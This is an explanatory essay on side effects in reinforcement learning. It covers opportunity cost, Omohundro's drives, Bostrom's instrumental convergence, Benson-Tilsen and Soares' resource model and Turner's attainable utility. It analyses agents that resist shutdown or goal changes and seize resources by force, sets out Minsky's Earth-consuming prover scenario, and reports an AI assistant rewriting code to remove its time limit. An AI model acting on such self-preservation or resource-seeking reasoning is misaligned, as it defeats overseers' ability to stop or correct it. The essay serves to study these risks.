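# Power-seeking and opportunity cost as sources of side effects in reinforcement learning agents

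## Rewards, policies and side effects

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens there. Training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour collects the largest total reward. In the process, the agent may change its environment in ways that nobody asked for. A robot might break furniture, for example, or a program might delete files. Researchers call such changes side effects, and two ideas are central to explaining them. Opportunity cost is the reward that an agent would give up by leaving something alone. Power-seeking is choosing actions that leave an agent better placed to reach many different goals, for example by gaining resources or staying switched on. Both ideas trace side effects to the reward and the way the environment works, without assuming malice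 or a built-in survival instinct.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the framing of side effects that most later papers use. It lists "avoiding negative side effects" as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the robot's path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over.

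### The room as a model

We can introduce the vocabulary with the same room, treating its floor as a grid of three rows of five squares. The robot starts with its box at the left end of the middle row and must bring the box to the right end. The vase stands on the square halfway between.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it consists of the robot's square and whether the vase is whole. That makes thirty combinations, one of which (the robot on the vase's square with the vase whole) can never occur. At each step the robot takes one of five actions: moving one square up, down, left or right, or doing nothing. The model also specifies the probability that each action leads from one state to another. On a dry floor every move succeeds, while on a slippery floor a move to the right might succeed nine times in ten. States, actions and these probabilities form a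 Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Most papers, including *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), also include a reward function and a discount rate in the definition.

The reward function assigns a number to each state. In this example, the reward is 1 if the robot has reached the right end with its box, and 0 otherwise. Two states have a reward of 1, one with the vase whole and one with the vase broken.

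The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes late rewards count for less than early ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so that the agent's total is

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the starting state, s₁ the next one, and so on. A single reward of 1 that lies N steps ahead is therefore worth γᴺ. Ten steps away it is worth about 0.35 if γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 if γ is 0.99, which is why people call an agent with γ near 1 patient. One can also read γ as the chance that the task goes on for another step, an interpretation that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, adopt from a standard textbook. On that reading an agent with γ = 0.99 faces a one in a hundred chance at every step that everything ends. A reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for this agent.

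A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. "Always move right" is a policy, and so is "go up a row, pass the vase, come down again". An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected discounted reward. The total that it collects on average from a given state is the optimal value of that state:

V*(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected total starting from s.

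A state's value depends on the reward function, so the same state can have high value under one reward function and none under another. Breaking the vase doesn't change the robot's value for delivering its box, but it reduces its value for putting flowers in that vase to zero. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also call optimal value "attainable utility", which suits discussions of how well the agent could pursue a goal from its current state.

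The optimal policy in this room breaks the vase. Walking around it takes two more moves, and for any γ below 1 that delay makes the reward worth less. The reward function doesn't depend on whether the vase breaks.

### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change to the world that the task does not call for and the reward function does not count. If a robot breaks a vase while crossing a room, the broken vase is a side effect, since the robot could have avoided it by taking slightly longer. Eggs broken to make an omelette are not a side effect, because the task requires breaking them. Krakovna and colleagues use these examples because both changes are irreversible but only the broken vase is objectionable. An absolute ban on irreversible changes would protect the vase, but it would also rule out making the omelette, however large the reward.

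The definition allows a side effect to be neutral or even welcome, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out. Amodei and colleagues nevertheless expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves and a disturbance tends to undo some of that. This argument is weaker when the existing state is bad, as in a burning building.

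A robot may also break a vase because it is clumsy, or because it is still learning and tries out a bad move. Lindner and colleagues set such cases aside by imagining that an oracle gives the designer an optimal policy for the chosen reward function. Any side effect that this policy would still cause comes from the reward function, so better learning will not remove it.

This matters for reading reports about the AI agents that people now use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of failures between people and their agents, uses the term "boundary violation" for cases where an agent does more than the user asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files, and 42% of the reports involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. These are side effects in the plain sense. But the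 same paper concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to the file system. A better-informed agent would not make that sort of mistake, whereas the robot in the room already knows exactly where the vase is.

### Why designers cannot list every bad effect

Designers can subtract reward when the robot breaks a vase, but this only works for side effects they have thought of. Amodei and colleagues point out that there may be many kinds of "vase". The robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and each possibility would need its own penalty. In practice, designers watch the agent, notice something bad, add a term to the reward function and train again. Krakovna and colleagues call this tedious, but their main objection is that it doesn't prevent side effects the designer neither foresaw nor observed.

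Several of these papers compare the difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 for AI systems that reason by formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden, strict logic can't determine its colour, because neither rule rules out that moving an object changes its colour. The programmer has to add that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. With M actions and N properties, this requires almost M × N statements about what does not happen, or nearly 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties.

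The analogy with the frame problem breaks down over what happens to properties that the designer doesn't mention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, logicians have more or less solved the technical frame problem, largely by formalising a default that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. A reward function has no such default, so a property it omits can take any value without reducing the agent's reward. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimises it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

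Lindner and colleagues describe the gap by splitting the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how the agent should treat its environment regardless of the task. Designers tend to get the task part roughly right, since the task is what they built the agent for. The environment part has to cover everything else that could happen, so designers tend to leave things out of it. The designer of the box-moving robot meant something closer to what Amodei and colleagues phrase as "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment," but nobody knows how to write those constraints out in full.

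### Indifference, and the pursuit of resources and options

The robot's reward is the same whether the vase is whole or broken. If someone moved the vase a metre to one side, the robot would pass it without breaking it. A reward that ignores the vase can still lead to great damage, because an optimal policy will cause any amount of harm that the reward leaves out if doing so brings even the smallest gain on the task.

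Other changes are worth making because they increase the reward the agent can collect later. Such changes are instrumental, meaning that they serve as a means to a further end. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee earns no reward for staying switched on, but it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so staying on is instrumental to its goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats Russell's short version of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead."

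An MDP represents shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave and which here has a reward of 0. Suppose the robot in the room now has endless work and earns a reward of 1 at every step. With γ = 0.99, its value is 100 while it stays on and 0 once it is off. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, the optimal policy acts to prevent it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that hides. The robot has this incentive even though the designer never included the off switch in the reward function, because being switched off removes all later reward.

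Resources and open options work in the same way, and the agent may acquire them long before it does any harm with them. Amodei and colleagues touch on this in 2016 when they suggest that designers might not want a cleaning robot to bring a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it has no plan to use the water there. They also compare an agent locked in a small room with an agent that holds the key. The key breaks nothing, but it brings much more of the world within the agent's reach, and for a wide range of tasks that is an advantage. (A later measure called POWER makes "an advantage for a wide range of tasks" exact.)

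Opportunity cost lets us compare sparing the vase with accepting shutdown. It is what a person gives up by taking one course of action instead of the best alternative. In an example from Turner and colleagues, someone who goes hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly. If catching a flight was the best other use of the day, the opportunity cost of the hike is the missed flight. An agent's opportunity cost is measured in reward. A robot that spares the vase loses only the small difference between an earlier reward and a later one, while a robot that accepts shutdown loses all the reward it would have collected afterwards. As γ approaches 1, making the robot more patient, a robot with a single box to deliver loses less by taking the detour, but a robot with endless work loses more by being off.

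*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for whether a change is a by-product of an agent's behaviour or a means to its reward. The test keeps the agent's chosen action fixed but supposes that one thing in the world turns out as it would have if the agent had acted differently. If the expected reward changes, the agent has an incentive to control that thing. For example, a robot that breaks a vase by walking straight ahead would get the same reward if it took the same path and the vase stayed whole, so it has no incentive to break the vase. A robot that disables its off switch would get less reward if the switch still worked, because someone would press it and stop the work, so the robot does have an incentive to control the switch. *Agent Incentives* (2021) calls this an "instrumental control incentive".

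The test applies to one variable at a time, which helps with mixed cases. If a heavy vase blocks a narrow corridor, the robot has an incentive to move the vase but none to change its condition. Soares's talk gives another mixed case, from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom causes a flood. Soares treats the broom as a program that maximises the expected score for a full cauldron. The flood results from indifference, because Mickey's objective left out the other things he cares about. The broom keeps pouring because another pail slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full, even when that probability is already 99.9%. Mickey then tries to stop the broom and fails. The broom's resistance is instrumental, because a program that can foresee a lower score after suspension has an incentive to prevent the suspension.

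*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) mentions a real case in which an AI research assistant with a strict time limit tried to rewrite the code to remove the limit instead of completing the task. The change looks instrumental because the limit was an obstacle to success, but one anecdote can't show whether anything like the calculation above led to it.

Researchers differ on what counts as a side effect. Turner and colleagues include disabling an off switch. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reserve the term for influence that the agent has no incentive to exert. They treat deliberate influence as a separate danger because a remedy for one may not address the other. For example, a content recommender can do well by making its users' tastes more predictable. A designer can remove this incentive by training the system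 on an objective that ignores whatever it gains through changes in those tastes, but the retrained system may still change them incidentally. Farquhar and colleagues compare the two dangers to safety and security in computing. Requiring a user to type out a full command before deleting a code repository guards well against accidents but does not stop someone who means to delete it.

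## The first arguments that most goals call for resources, 2008 to 2016

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, gather resources, guard their goals and improve their own workings, largely regardless of their particular reward. He called these tendencies drives, meaning that they are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

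### Omohundro's drives

His main example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, he predicts that without very careful design this robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. The argument for self-protection goes roughly like this:

1. The robot compares actions by how much chess it predicts will follow from each.
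2. Once it is off, it plays no more chess.
3. Allowing a shutdown therefore scores lower than preventing one, provided that prevention is possible and doesn't cost more chess than it saves.
4. None of this depends on chess. Any goal that the robot can serve better while running gives the same result.

The other drives follow the same pattern. Space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) help with almost any goal, so actions that bring in more of them score higher. Some of those resources will belong to somebody, and Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later statement of the argument, lists trade as one way to get them, followed by manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Self-improvement scores well because the robot has to develop a faster chess algorithm only once to benefit in every later game. The earlier it does this, the more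 games benefit.

It is less obvious why an agent would preserve its goal. Suppose the chess robot expects to play 1,000 more games, and its owner proposes to reprogram it for draughts. The robot might become excellent at draughts, but it currently judges the proposal by how many chess games would follow. That number is zero, so it has a reason to resist. Omohundro allows for some exceptions, such as an agent that deletes a bulky part of its goal it never expects to use, or one that visibly adopts a desire for revenge to deter attackers.

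All this assumes that the system chooses whatever scores highest by some consistent measure. Omohundro defends this assumption by pointing to the losses that inconsistent preferences cause. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for tickets and end up where they started. By a theorem in economics, an agent avoids such losses only if it behaves as though it maximises the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome much as a reward function does to each state. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to find and remove their own inconsistencies.

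The move to a utility function is probably the weakest step in Omohundro's 2008 paper. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of the paper, identifies this move as a key assumption. It also objects to his use of human self-improvement as evidence, since plenty of people show no interest in improving themselves in his sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) accepts most of the conclusions but notes that an agent has little to lose from inconsistency if it doesn't expect to meet anyone who will exploit it.

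### Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom, a philosopher, put the argument into the form that most later writers use. He starts from his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one the agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent system could, for example, care only about the decimals of pi. If the thesis is right, we can infer little about an agent's goals from its intelligence alone.

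According to the instrumental convergence thesis, we can predict something about an agent's means even without knowing its final goal. Certain things would raise the agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The thesis thus combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will do. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad later challenged the use of the thesis to argue that AI systems will seek power.

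Bostrom names five means that would help an agent reach most goals: self-preservation, keeping its final goals intact, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He says their value depends on the agent's situation. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as some copy keeps the goal. An agent with reliable expert advisers may not need much knowledge itself. Resources are worth acquiring only if the agent has the technology to get them without much effort and use them, and rivals may already have taken them.

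Even an agent with a modest goal can have reason to keep gathering resources. Bostrom considers an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still raise the probability that there are 32 and that all of them meet the specification by checking repeatedly, with better instruments. Each check raises the probability by less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and checking doesn't require giving up anything it values, it keeps checking and keeps gathering resources for more checks. The enchanted broom in *Fantasia* kept pouring water for the same reason. The argument assumes that the agent maximises the probability of success, so it doesn't apply to one that stops at 99%.

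### The Riemann hypothesis

An older thought experiment shows how these incentives produce side effects. An AI tasked with proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, may decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that search for a proof more efficiently. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) credits the thought experiment to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

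This AI's goal depends only on the proof, and it has no hostility toward people. But matter that it leaves in houses, farms and human bodies doesn't contribute to the search. Sparing people therefore has an opportunity cost, and nothing in the goal offsets even a small one.

Under Carey and colleagues' test, the AI has no incentive to kill anyone, because it would finish the proof just as soon if everyone somehow survived the loss of the planet. It does have an incentive to control the planet's matter, because the proof would take longer if the AI left that matter alone. The deaths are a side effect of taking the matter. Moving the vase would have protected it from the robot, but people have nowhere to move, because the agent has a use for matter everywhere.

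Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." If somebody could switch an AI off before it finished its task, the AI would also have an incentive to control that person.

### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out to turn these arguments into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into n regions. At each step region i is in some state sᵢ, and the agent chooses an action aᵢ for every region. A fixed rule then gives the region's next state:

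next state of region i = Tᵢ(aᵢ, sᵢ)

The agent also holds a stock of resources and divides it among the regions at each step. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent allocates there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources can be energy, matter, or technology that lets the agent take new actions. The regions affect one another only through this shared stock.

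The agent's utility depends on the final state of the universe and is a sum over the regions:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Unlike the MDPs of the previous section, this model has no discount rate and no chance events. The agent picks a feasible sequence of actions that ends in the highest total. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ assigns the same value to every state of that region. Anything the agent does in such a region is purely instrumental.

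The theorems rely on what the paper calls a "cheap lunch". This is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used and at least one action produces something new. The main result compares two quantities. Let u be the highest utility that the agent can reach in all the other regions without any resources from region i. Let b be a plan for those other regions that runs on resources from a cheap lunch in region i, where the cheap lunch itself ties up only resources that b can spare. Finally, let Δuᵢ be the largest difference that the state of region i can make to the agent's utility. Then:

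if U(b) > u + Δuᵢ, every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i.

The proof is short. A strategy that takes nothing from region i scores at most u elsewhere, plus the best possible score for region i. A strategy that takes the resources scores U(b) elsewhere, plus at least the worst possible score for region i. The best and worst scores for region i differ by Δuᵢ. So if U(b) exceeds u by more than Δuᵢ, taking the resources scores higher, even if it leaves region i in its worst possible state.

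If the agent doesn't care about a region, Δuᵢ is zero and the condition becomes U(b) > u, so any gain elsewhere satisfies it.

### Two regions with numbers

Suppose there are only two regions, a workshop and an inhabited valley. The agent's utility is the number of computers in the workshop at the end. It starts with 10 units of energy, and each computer takes one unit to build. The valley contains fuel. Extracting the fuel ruins the valley and ties up 2 units of energy for one step, after which the agent gets those 2 units back plus 6 more.

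The agent builds 10 computers without the fuel, so u = 10, and 16 with it, so U(b) = 16. If the agent is indifferent to the valley, every optimal strategy involves extracting fuel. The table compares the totals for leaving the valley alone and for extracting all the fuel, in this case and four variations on it.

| Situation | Leave the valley alone | Extract all the fuel | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
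| The valley counts for nothing | 10 | 16 | Extract |
| An intact valley counts for 4 | 14 | 16 | Extract |
| An intact valley counts for 9 | 19 | 16 | Leave |
| The valley counts for nothing, and the workshop has room for only 10 computers | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| The valley counts for nothing, and extraction uses up 8 units to get 6 | 10 | 8 | Leave |

In the second row, the agent values the valley but still ruins it, because the valley's value of 4 is less than that of the 6 extra computers. The tie in the fourth row illustrates a weaker theorem in the same paper: if a cheap lunch exists in a region that the agent is indifferent to, at least one optimal strategy takes it, even when the resources have no use. The agent might leave the valley intact in that case, but its goal gives it no reason to.

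The theorem's condition is sufficient for interference but not necessary, so an agent may still interfere with a region that doesn't meet it. In the third row, for example, an intact valley counts for 9, and leaving it alone scores 19 in total. If the agent could also extract just 2 units of fuel while lowering the valley's value by only 1, it would score 12 for the computers and 8 for the valley, for a higher total of 20. The agent reliably stays out only if no amount of extraction gains it more than it loses through the energy used and the damage that its own utility function counts.

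Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer two reasons for optimism. One is the physicist Frank Tipler's view that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. If the agent in our example also has an asteroid that yields 1,000 units, it can build 1,010 computers without the valley and 1,016 with it, so it still extracts the fuel. Anyone who claims that an agent would leave the Earth alone must therefore argue that stripping it would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that implausible, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Their conclusion is easier to reach because the model lets the agent act in every region at every step. An agent with one mining fleet would have to choose where to send it, and might well choose the asteroid.

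The other reason, which they attribute to Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall, is that trade and cooperation are useful for most goals too. In the model, the agent cooperates only as long as that is its best way to get resources. Suppose the valley's residents would sell fuel at a net gain to the agent of 4 units, and the agent could instead seize 6 units but would use up 3 overcoming their resistance. Trade then brings in 4 units and force only 3, so the agent trades. If the agent grows stronger and force uses up only 1 unit, force brings in 5, so the agent seizes the fuel instead.

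Even an agent that cares about a region may not preserve what the people there value. In a toy world called the Bit Universe, each region is a row of symbols, either 0 or 1. The agent can burn a symbol for one unit of energy, which turns it permanently into X, or spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose the people in one region like their row as it is, 0110. An agent that is indifferent to the region, and has enough 0s to flip elsewhere, burns the row to XXXX. An agent that values 1s in this region above all others burns the first 0 and uses the energy to flip the last, which gives X111. The people lose their pattern in both cases, because even the second agent values 1s rather than the pattern.

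Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their theorems are not mathematically difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro convincing. Their formal version adds a statement of the conditions under which the argument holds. It covers resources much better than survival, because the model places the agent outside the universe it acts on and can represent its death only crudely. It also considers one utility function at a time and doesn't count how many meet the condition, so the "most" in "most goals" remains informal. The theorems about MDPs that began to appear in 2019 do count reward functions.

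### The objection that this projects human instincts onto machines

Many scientists think these arguments wrongly attribute human motives to machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), wrote that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador developed the point in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that intelligence helped our primate ancestors dominate one another, so we tend to assume that it brings a desire to dominate. But that desire came from natural selection, which AI systems never went through. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly solitary lives, and the females don't seek dominance at all.

 

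This is a fair reply to *The Terminator*, but it misses Omohundro's argument, which rests on usefulness, not instinct. Even without fear, the chess robot can't play chess once it is off, so staying on is useful for its goal. The advantage of the 16 computers over the 10 is likewise a matter of arithmetic. Bostrom opens with a warning against reading human motives into machines, and he avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He notes that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, yet most people do it because it averts trouble that would get in the way of their other goals. LeCun and Zador also write that intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but they disagree with him about what follows once someone has set the goal.

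Some critics answer that designers will set the utility function sensibly. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* argues that properly designed systems have conditional goals under outside control, and Pinker expected progress to be slow enough to leave plenty of time to build in safeguards. In the model, this means giving the valley enough weight of the right kind in the utility function. That could work, but designers would again face the difficulty of listing everything that matters.

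Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raises a more fundamental objection in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to create subgoals will realise that it must survive to achieve the goals we gave it. Mitchell replies that people don't work like that. Someone who goes to fetch you a coffee doesn't first try to accumulate all the world's resources and make sure nobody can stop them.

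People who fetch coffee don't try to seize the world's resources, partly because they have many other goals that doing so would serve terribly. But people also don't search through every possible plan for the one with the highest score, and an AI system might not either. Mitchell's objection therefore applies to the first step of Omohundro's argument, where the robot ranks all its actions by a single measure. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede much of this. They write that exact maximisation is impossible in any realistic environment, and that their model can't be used to predict when an agent with limited computing power would start seizing resources.

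## Opportunity cost and the incentive to change the world, 2018 to 2020

Benson-Tilsen and Soares worked out when an agent would strip a region of its resources, but they had no general measure of how this would affect anyone else's prospects. In 2018 Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, began to develop one. He wanted to limit an AI system's side effects without having to list them. He proposed tracking how each action changes the agent's ability to achieve many goals, including goals it doesn't have.

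### Two kinds of commitment

Turner treats an action as a commitment to some part of the space of possible outcomes. Compared with doing nothing, an action can restrict the set of outcomes the agent can still reach, which he calls opportunity cost. It can also enlarge that set, which he calls instrumental convergence because being able to reach more outcomes helps with many different goals.

His simplest example of opportunity cost has four points in a row, A, B, C and D. An agent at C can move to a neighbouring point each turn. If there is a reward at B, the agent may move there, but then it can no longer reach D in one turn.

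In another example, an agent is next to a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. Turner considers four goals: painting the neighbouring square, keeping that square unpainted, being in the closet and being outside it. At the start, the agent can achieve any of them. If it knocks over the bucket, it can no longer keep the square unpainted. If it enters the closet, it can no longer paint the square or be outside, because it can't get back out.

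An off switch illustrates the opposite kind of commitment. A robot stands in a row of three squares, and its goal is to be in one of them. It believes a person is 95% likely to switch it off. If the robot does nothing, it has only a 5% chance of achieving its goal, whichever square that is. If it disables the switch, it is certain to be able to reach any of the three. Disabling the switch therefore helps with every goal in the example.

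Commitments also differ in size. Painting one car pink leaves almost every other goal as attainable as before, while filling the universe with pink cars leaves little matter or energy for anything else. Improving an algorithm for one narrow task gives an agent little ability to do other things, but building a powerful general-purpose optimiser improves its prospects for nearly every goal.

The two kinds of commitment overlap. Moving from C to B puts D out of reach for the next turn but brings A within reach. An agent may also enlarge its options now in order to use them up later. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) compares this to a consumer who earns money in order to spend it. One of his earlier exercises concerns a lottery winner who spends most of the prize on a majority stake in a logging company, which fails two months later. The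 winner trades most of the freedom the money provided for control of one company, then loses that control when the company fails.

In 2018 Turner also proved that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. This result is weaker than it sounds because he counts every computable utility function with values between 0 and 1 as a goal, including trivial variants of the agent's own. For example, halving all the values in the agent's utility function gives a formally different function that rises and falls with the original. A more informative question is how widely a change affects goals that really differ.

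### From changes in the world to changes in what is attainable

In a series of illustrated essays in 2019 and 2020, Turner argued that measuring side effects should start from attainable utility, the optimal value V*(s) of each goal from the agent's present state, rather than from how much the world has changed. On his account, an event is a big deal to someone if it changes how well that person can get what they want.

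The physical size of a change is a poor guide to how much it affects an agent. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would change the universe enormously without changing anyone's prospects, while losing your keys changes the world very little but can ruin your day. The same event can also help one agent and harm another. When the sea covers a forest, the deer's chances of survival fall and the fish's rise, so no single figure for the size of the flood describes its effect on both. The effect also depends on what an agent can do. Ore in the hills doesn't help settlers until they have tools that can reach it.

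Turner calls an impact "objective" if it matters to agents in general. A cash windfall is an example, since it helps both a person who wants to buy a friend a gift and a person who only wants pebbles. He uses "value impact" for changes that matter only to agents with particular goals.

Readers raised several objections in the discussion of *Attainable Utility Theory*, one of these essays. One reader wrote that a passenger's announcement of a destination has a great impact on what the taxi driver does next, even if no address is better than another. Turner replied that the driver has learned something but can get what they want just as well as before. Another reader imagined learning that a distant planet, where joy and suffering exactly cancelled out by the reader's own morality, had exploded long ago. The reader said the news would still feel like a big deal, although it wouldn't affect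 anything they could achieve. Turner answered that it wouldn't feel that way to him.

These exchanges suggest that attainable utility doesn't capture everything people mean by impact. There is little evidence for the theory as psychology, mainly Turner's own introspection and the reactions of about twenty people who had seen the first part of the series. But the study of side effects doesn't need a theory of feelings. When a third reader said that the claim was hard to make without it being tautological, Turner agreed that it was a tautology but said it was still worth stating. His reason was that almost all earlier writing had focused on vases and states of the world, and had omitted the point that people want an AI system to leave them able to get what they want.

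### An environment and its optimal values

Turner proves that describing an environment by what agents can attain in it leaves nothing out, provided the environment has finitely many states and each action has only one possible result. If we know the optimal values for every reward function, we can work out which states lead to which others.

A small world that Turner uses elsewhere illustrates this. It has a purple state on the left, a green state on the right and one in the centre. From the centre, the agent must move to purple or green. From either end, it can stay or return to the centre. Suppose there are three goals, each of which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in one particular state. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are as follows.

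| State that pays | Starting from purple | Starting from the centre | Starting from green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Centre | 4.74 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| Green | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

Someone who had only this table could recover both the discount rate and the map:

1. If only green pays, the highest value is 10, at green itself. The next highest is 9, at the centre, so the centre must be one step from green, and γ must be 9/10.
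2. At this γ, a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to exactly 10, so the agent can stay in green.
3. The value at purple is 8.1, which is 10 multiplied by 0.9 twice, so purple is two steps from green. The values for the purple goal give the mirror image.
4. If only the centre pays, its own value is 5.26, or 1/(1 − 0.9²). This is the total for collecting 1 at every second step, so the agent can't stay in the centre but can return to it two steps later. The value of 4.74 at each end is 0.9 times as much, so each end is one step away from the centre.

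The proof requires only one reward function per state, which gives reward in that state alone. It also requires knowing which reward function produced which values, because two different environments can have the same values under different reward functions.

The result fails when actions have random outcomes. Suppose the agent in the centre could also toss a coin to decide whether it goes to purple or green. Since it can already go to either for certain, the coin toss never beats the better of the two. The optimal values are the same with or without the coin toss, so we can't tell from them whether the agent has that option.

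This theorem resolves the concern about lost information, but it doesn't show that attainable utility is the better measure of side effects. The equivalence works in both directions, so a measure based on states could in principle capture the same harms. And in practice, a system can track only some goals, which may miss parts of the environment that matter.

### The cost of restraint

An agent's reason to change something depends on its own reward. To measure this reason, we can take some part of the world, X, and compare the agent's best total with the best total it could get while leaving X unchanged:

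cost of restraint = V*(s) − (the maximum, over all policies that leave X unchanged, of the expected total starting from s)

The name and the formula are coined here to put several examples on one scale, and they don't come from Turner's work.

The cost is never negative, because the policies that leave X unchanged are among those the agent could choose. If the cost is zero, at least one optimal policy leaves X alone, though others may not. If it is positive, every optimal policy changes X or risks changing it.

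In the valley model, which has no discounting, the opportunity cost of leaving the valley alone is 6 if the agent is indifferent to the valley and 2 if an intact valley counts for 4. For the robot with endless work and γ = 0.99, the opportunity cost of accepting an immediate shutdown is 99, which is all of its discounted reward except the reward for the present step. This assumes that blocking the switch would take no time away from its work.

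The formula measures how strongly a reward function favours a change, whether or not the designer wanted it, so a high value doesn't make the change a side effect. A cook who leaves the eggs unbroken, for example, loses the whole value of the omelette, but breaking them is an intended part of making it.

Suppose the robot gets a single reward of 1 when it delivers its box, which takes 4 steps if it goes through the vase and 6 if it goes around. Going around then lowers its discounted return by γ⁴ − γ⁶. This is 0.815 − 0.735 = 0.079 at γ = 0.95, and 0.961 − 0.941 = 0.019 at γ = 0.99 (the differences use unrounded figures).

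A designer who had thought of the vase could easily outweigh this incentive with a penalty for breaking it. The robot reaches the vase after two steps, so a penalty of p reduces the total by γ²p. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to make the robot walk around the vase.

Resource gathering behaves differently. Suppose an agent can start work now and earn 1 per step for ever, or spend five steps gathering resources without pay and then earn 2 per step. The two totals are:

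- Working at once: 1/(1 − γ)
- Gathering first: 2γ⁵/(1 − γ)

Gathering is the better choice if 2γ⁵ exceeds 1, which requires γ above about 0.87. Below that, the agent has no reason to gather the resources. The table compares how much the agent loses through restraint in the two cases, both as an amount and as a share of its best total.

| γ | Cost of sparing the vase | Cost of leaving the resources alone |
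|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.147 (36%) | 0 (0%) |
| 0.95 | 0.079 (10%) | 10.95 (35%) |
| 0.99 | 0.019 (2%) | 90.20 (47%) |

Patience thus weakens the incentive to break the vase and strengthens the incentive to gather resources. Gathering has a fixed price at the beginning and a benefit that never ends, so the more the agent values later rewards, the better the bargain. (For very impatient agents, the absolute cost of sparing the vase is also small, because the reward itself is worth little to them. As a share of the best total, the cost is 1 − γ², which falls steadily as γ rises.)

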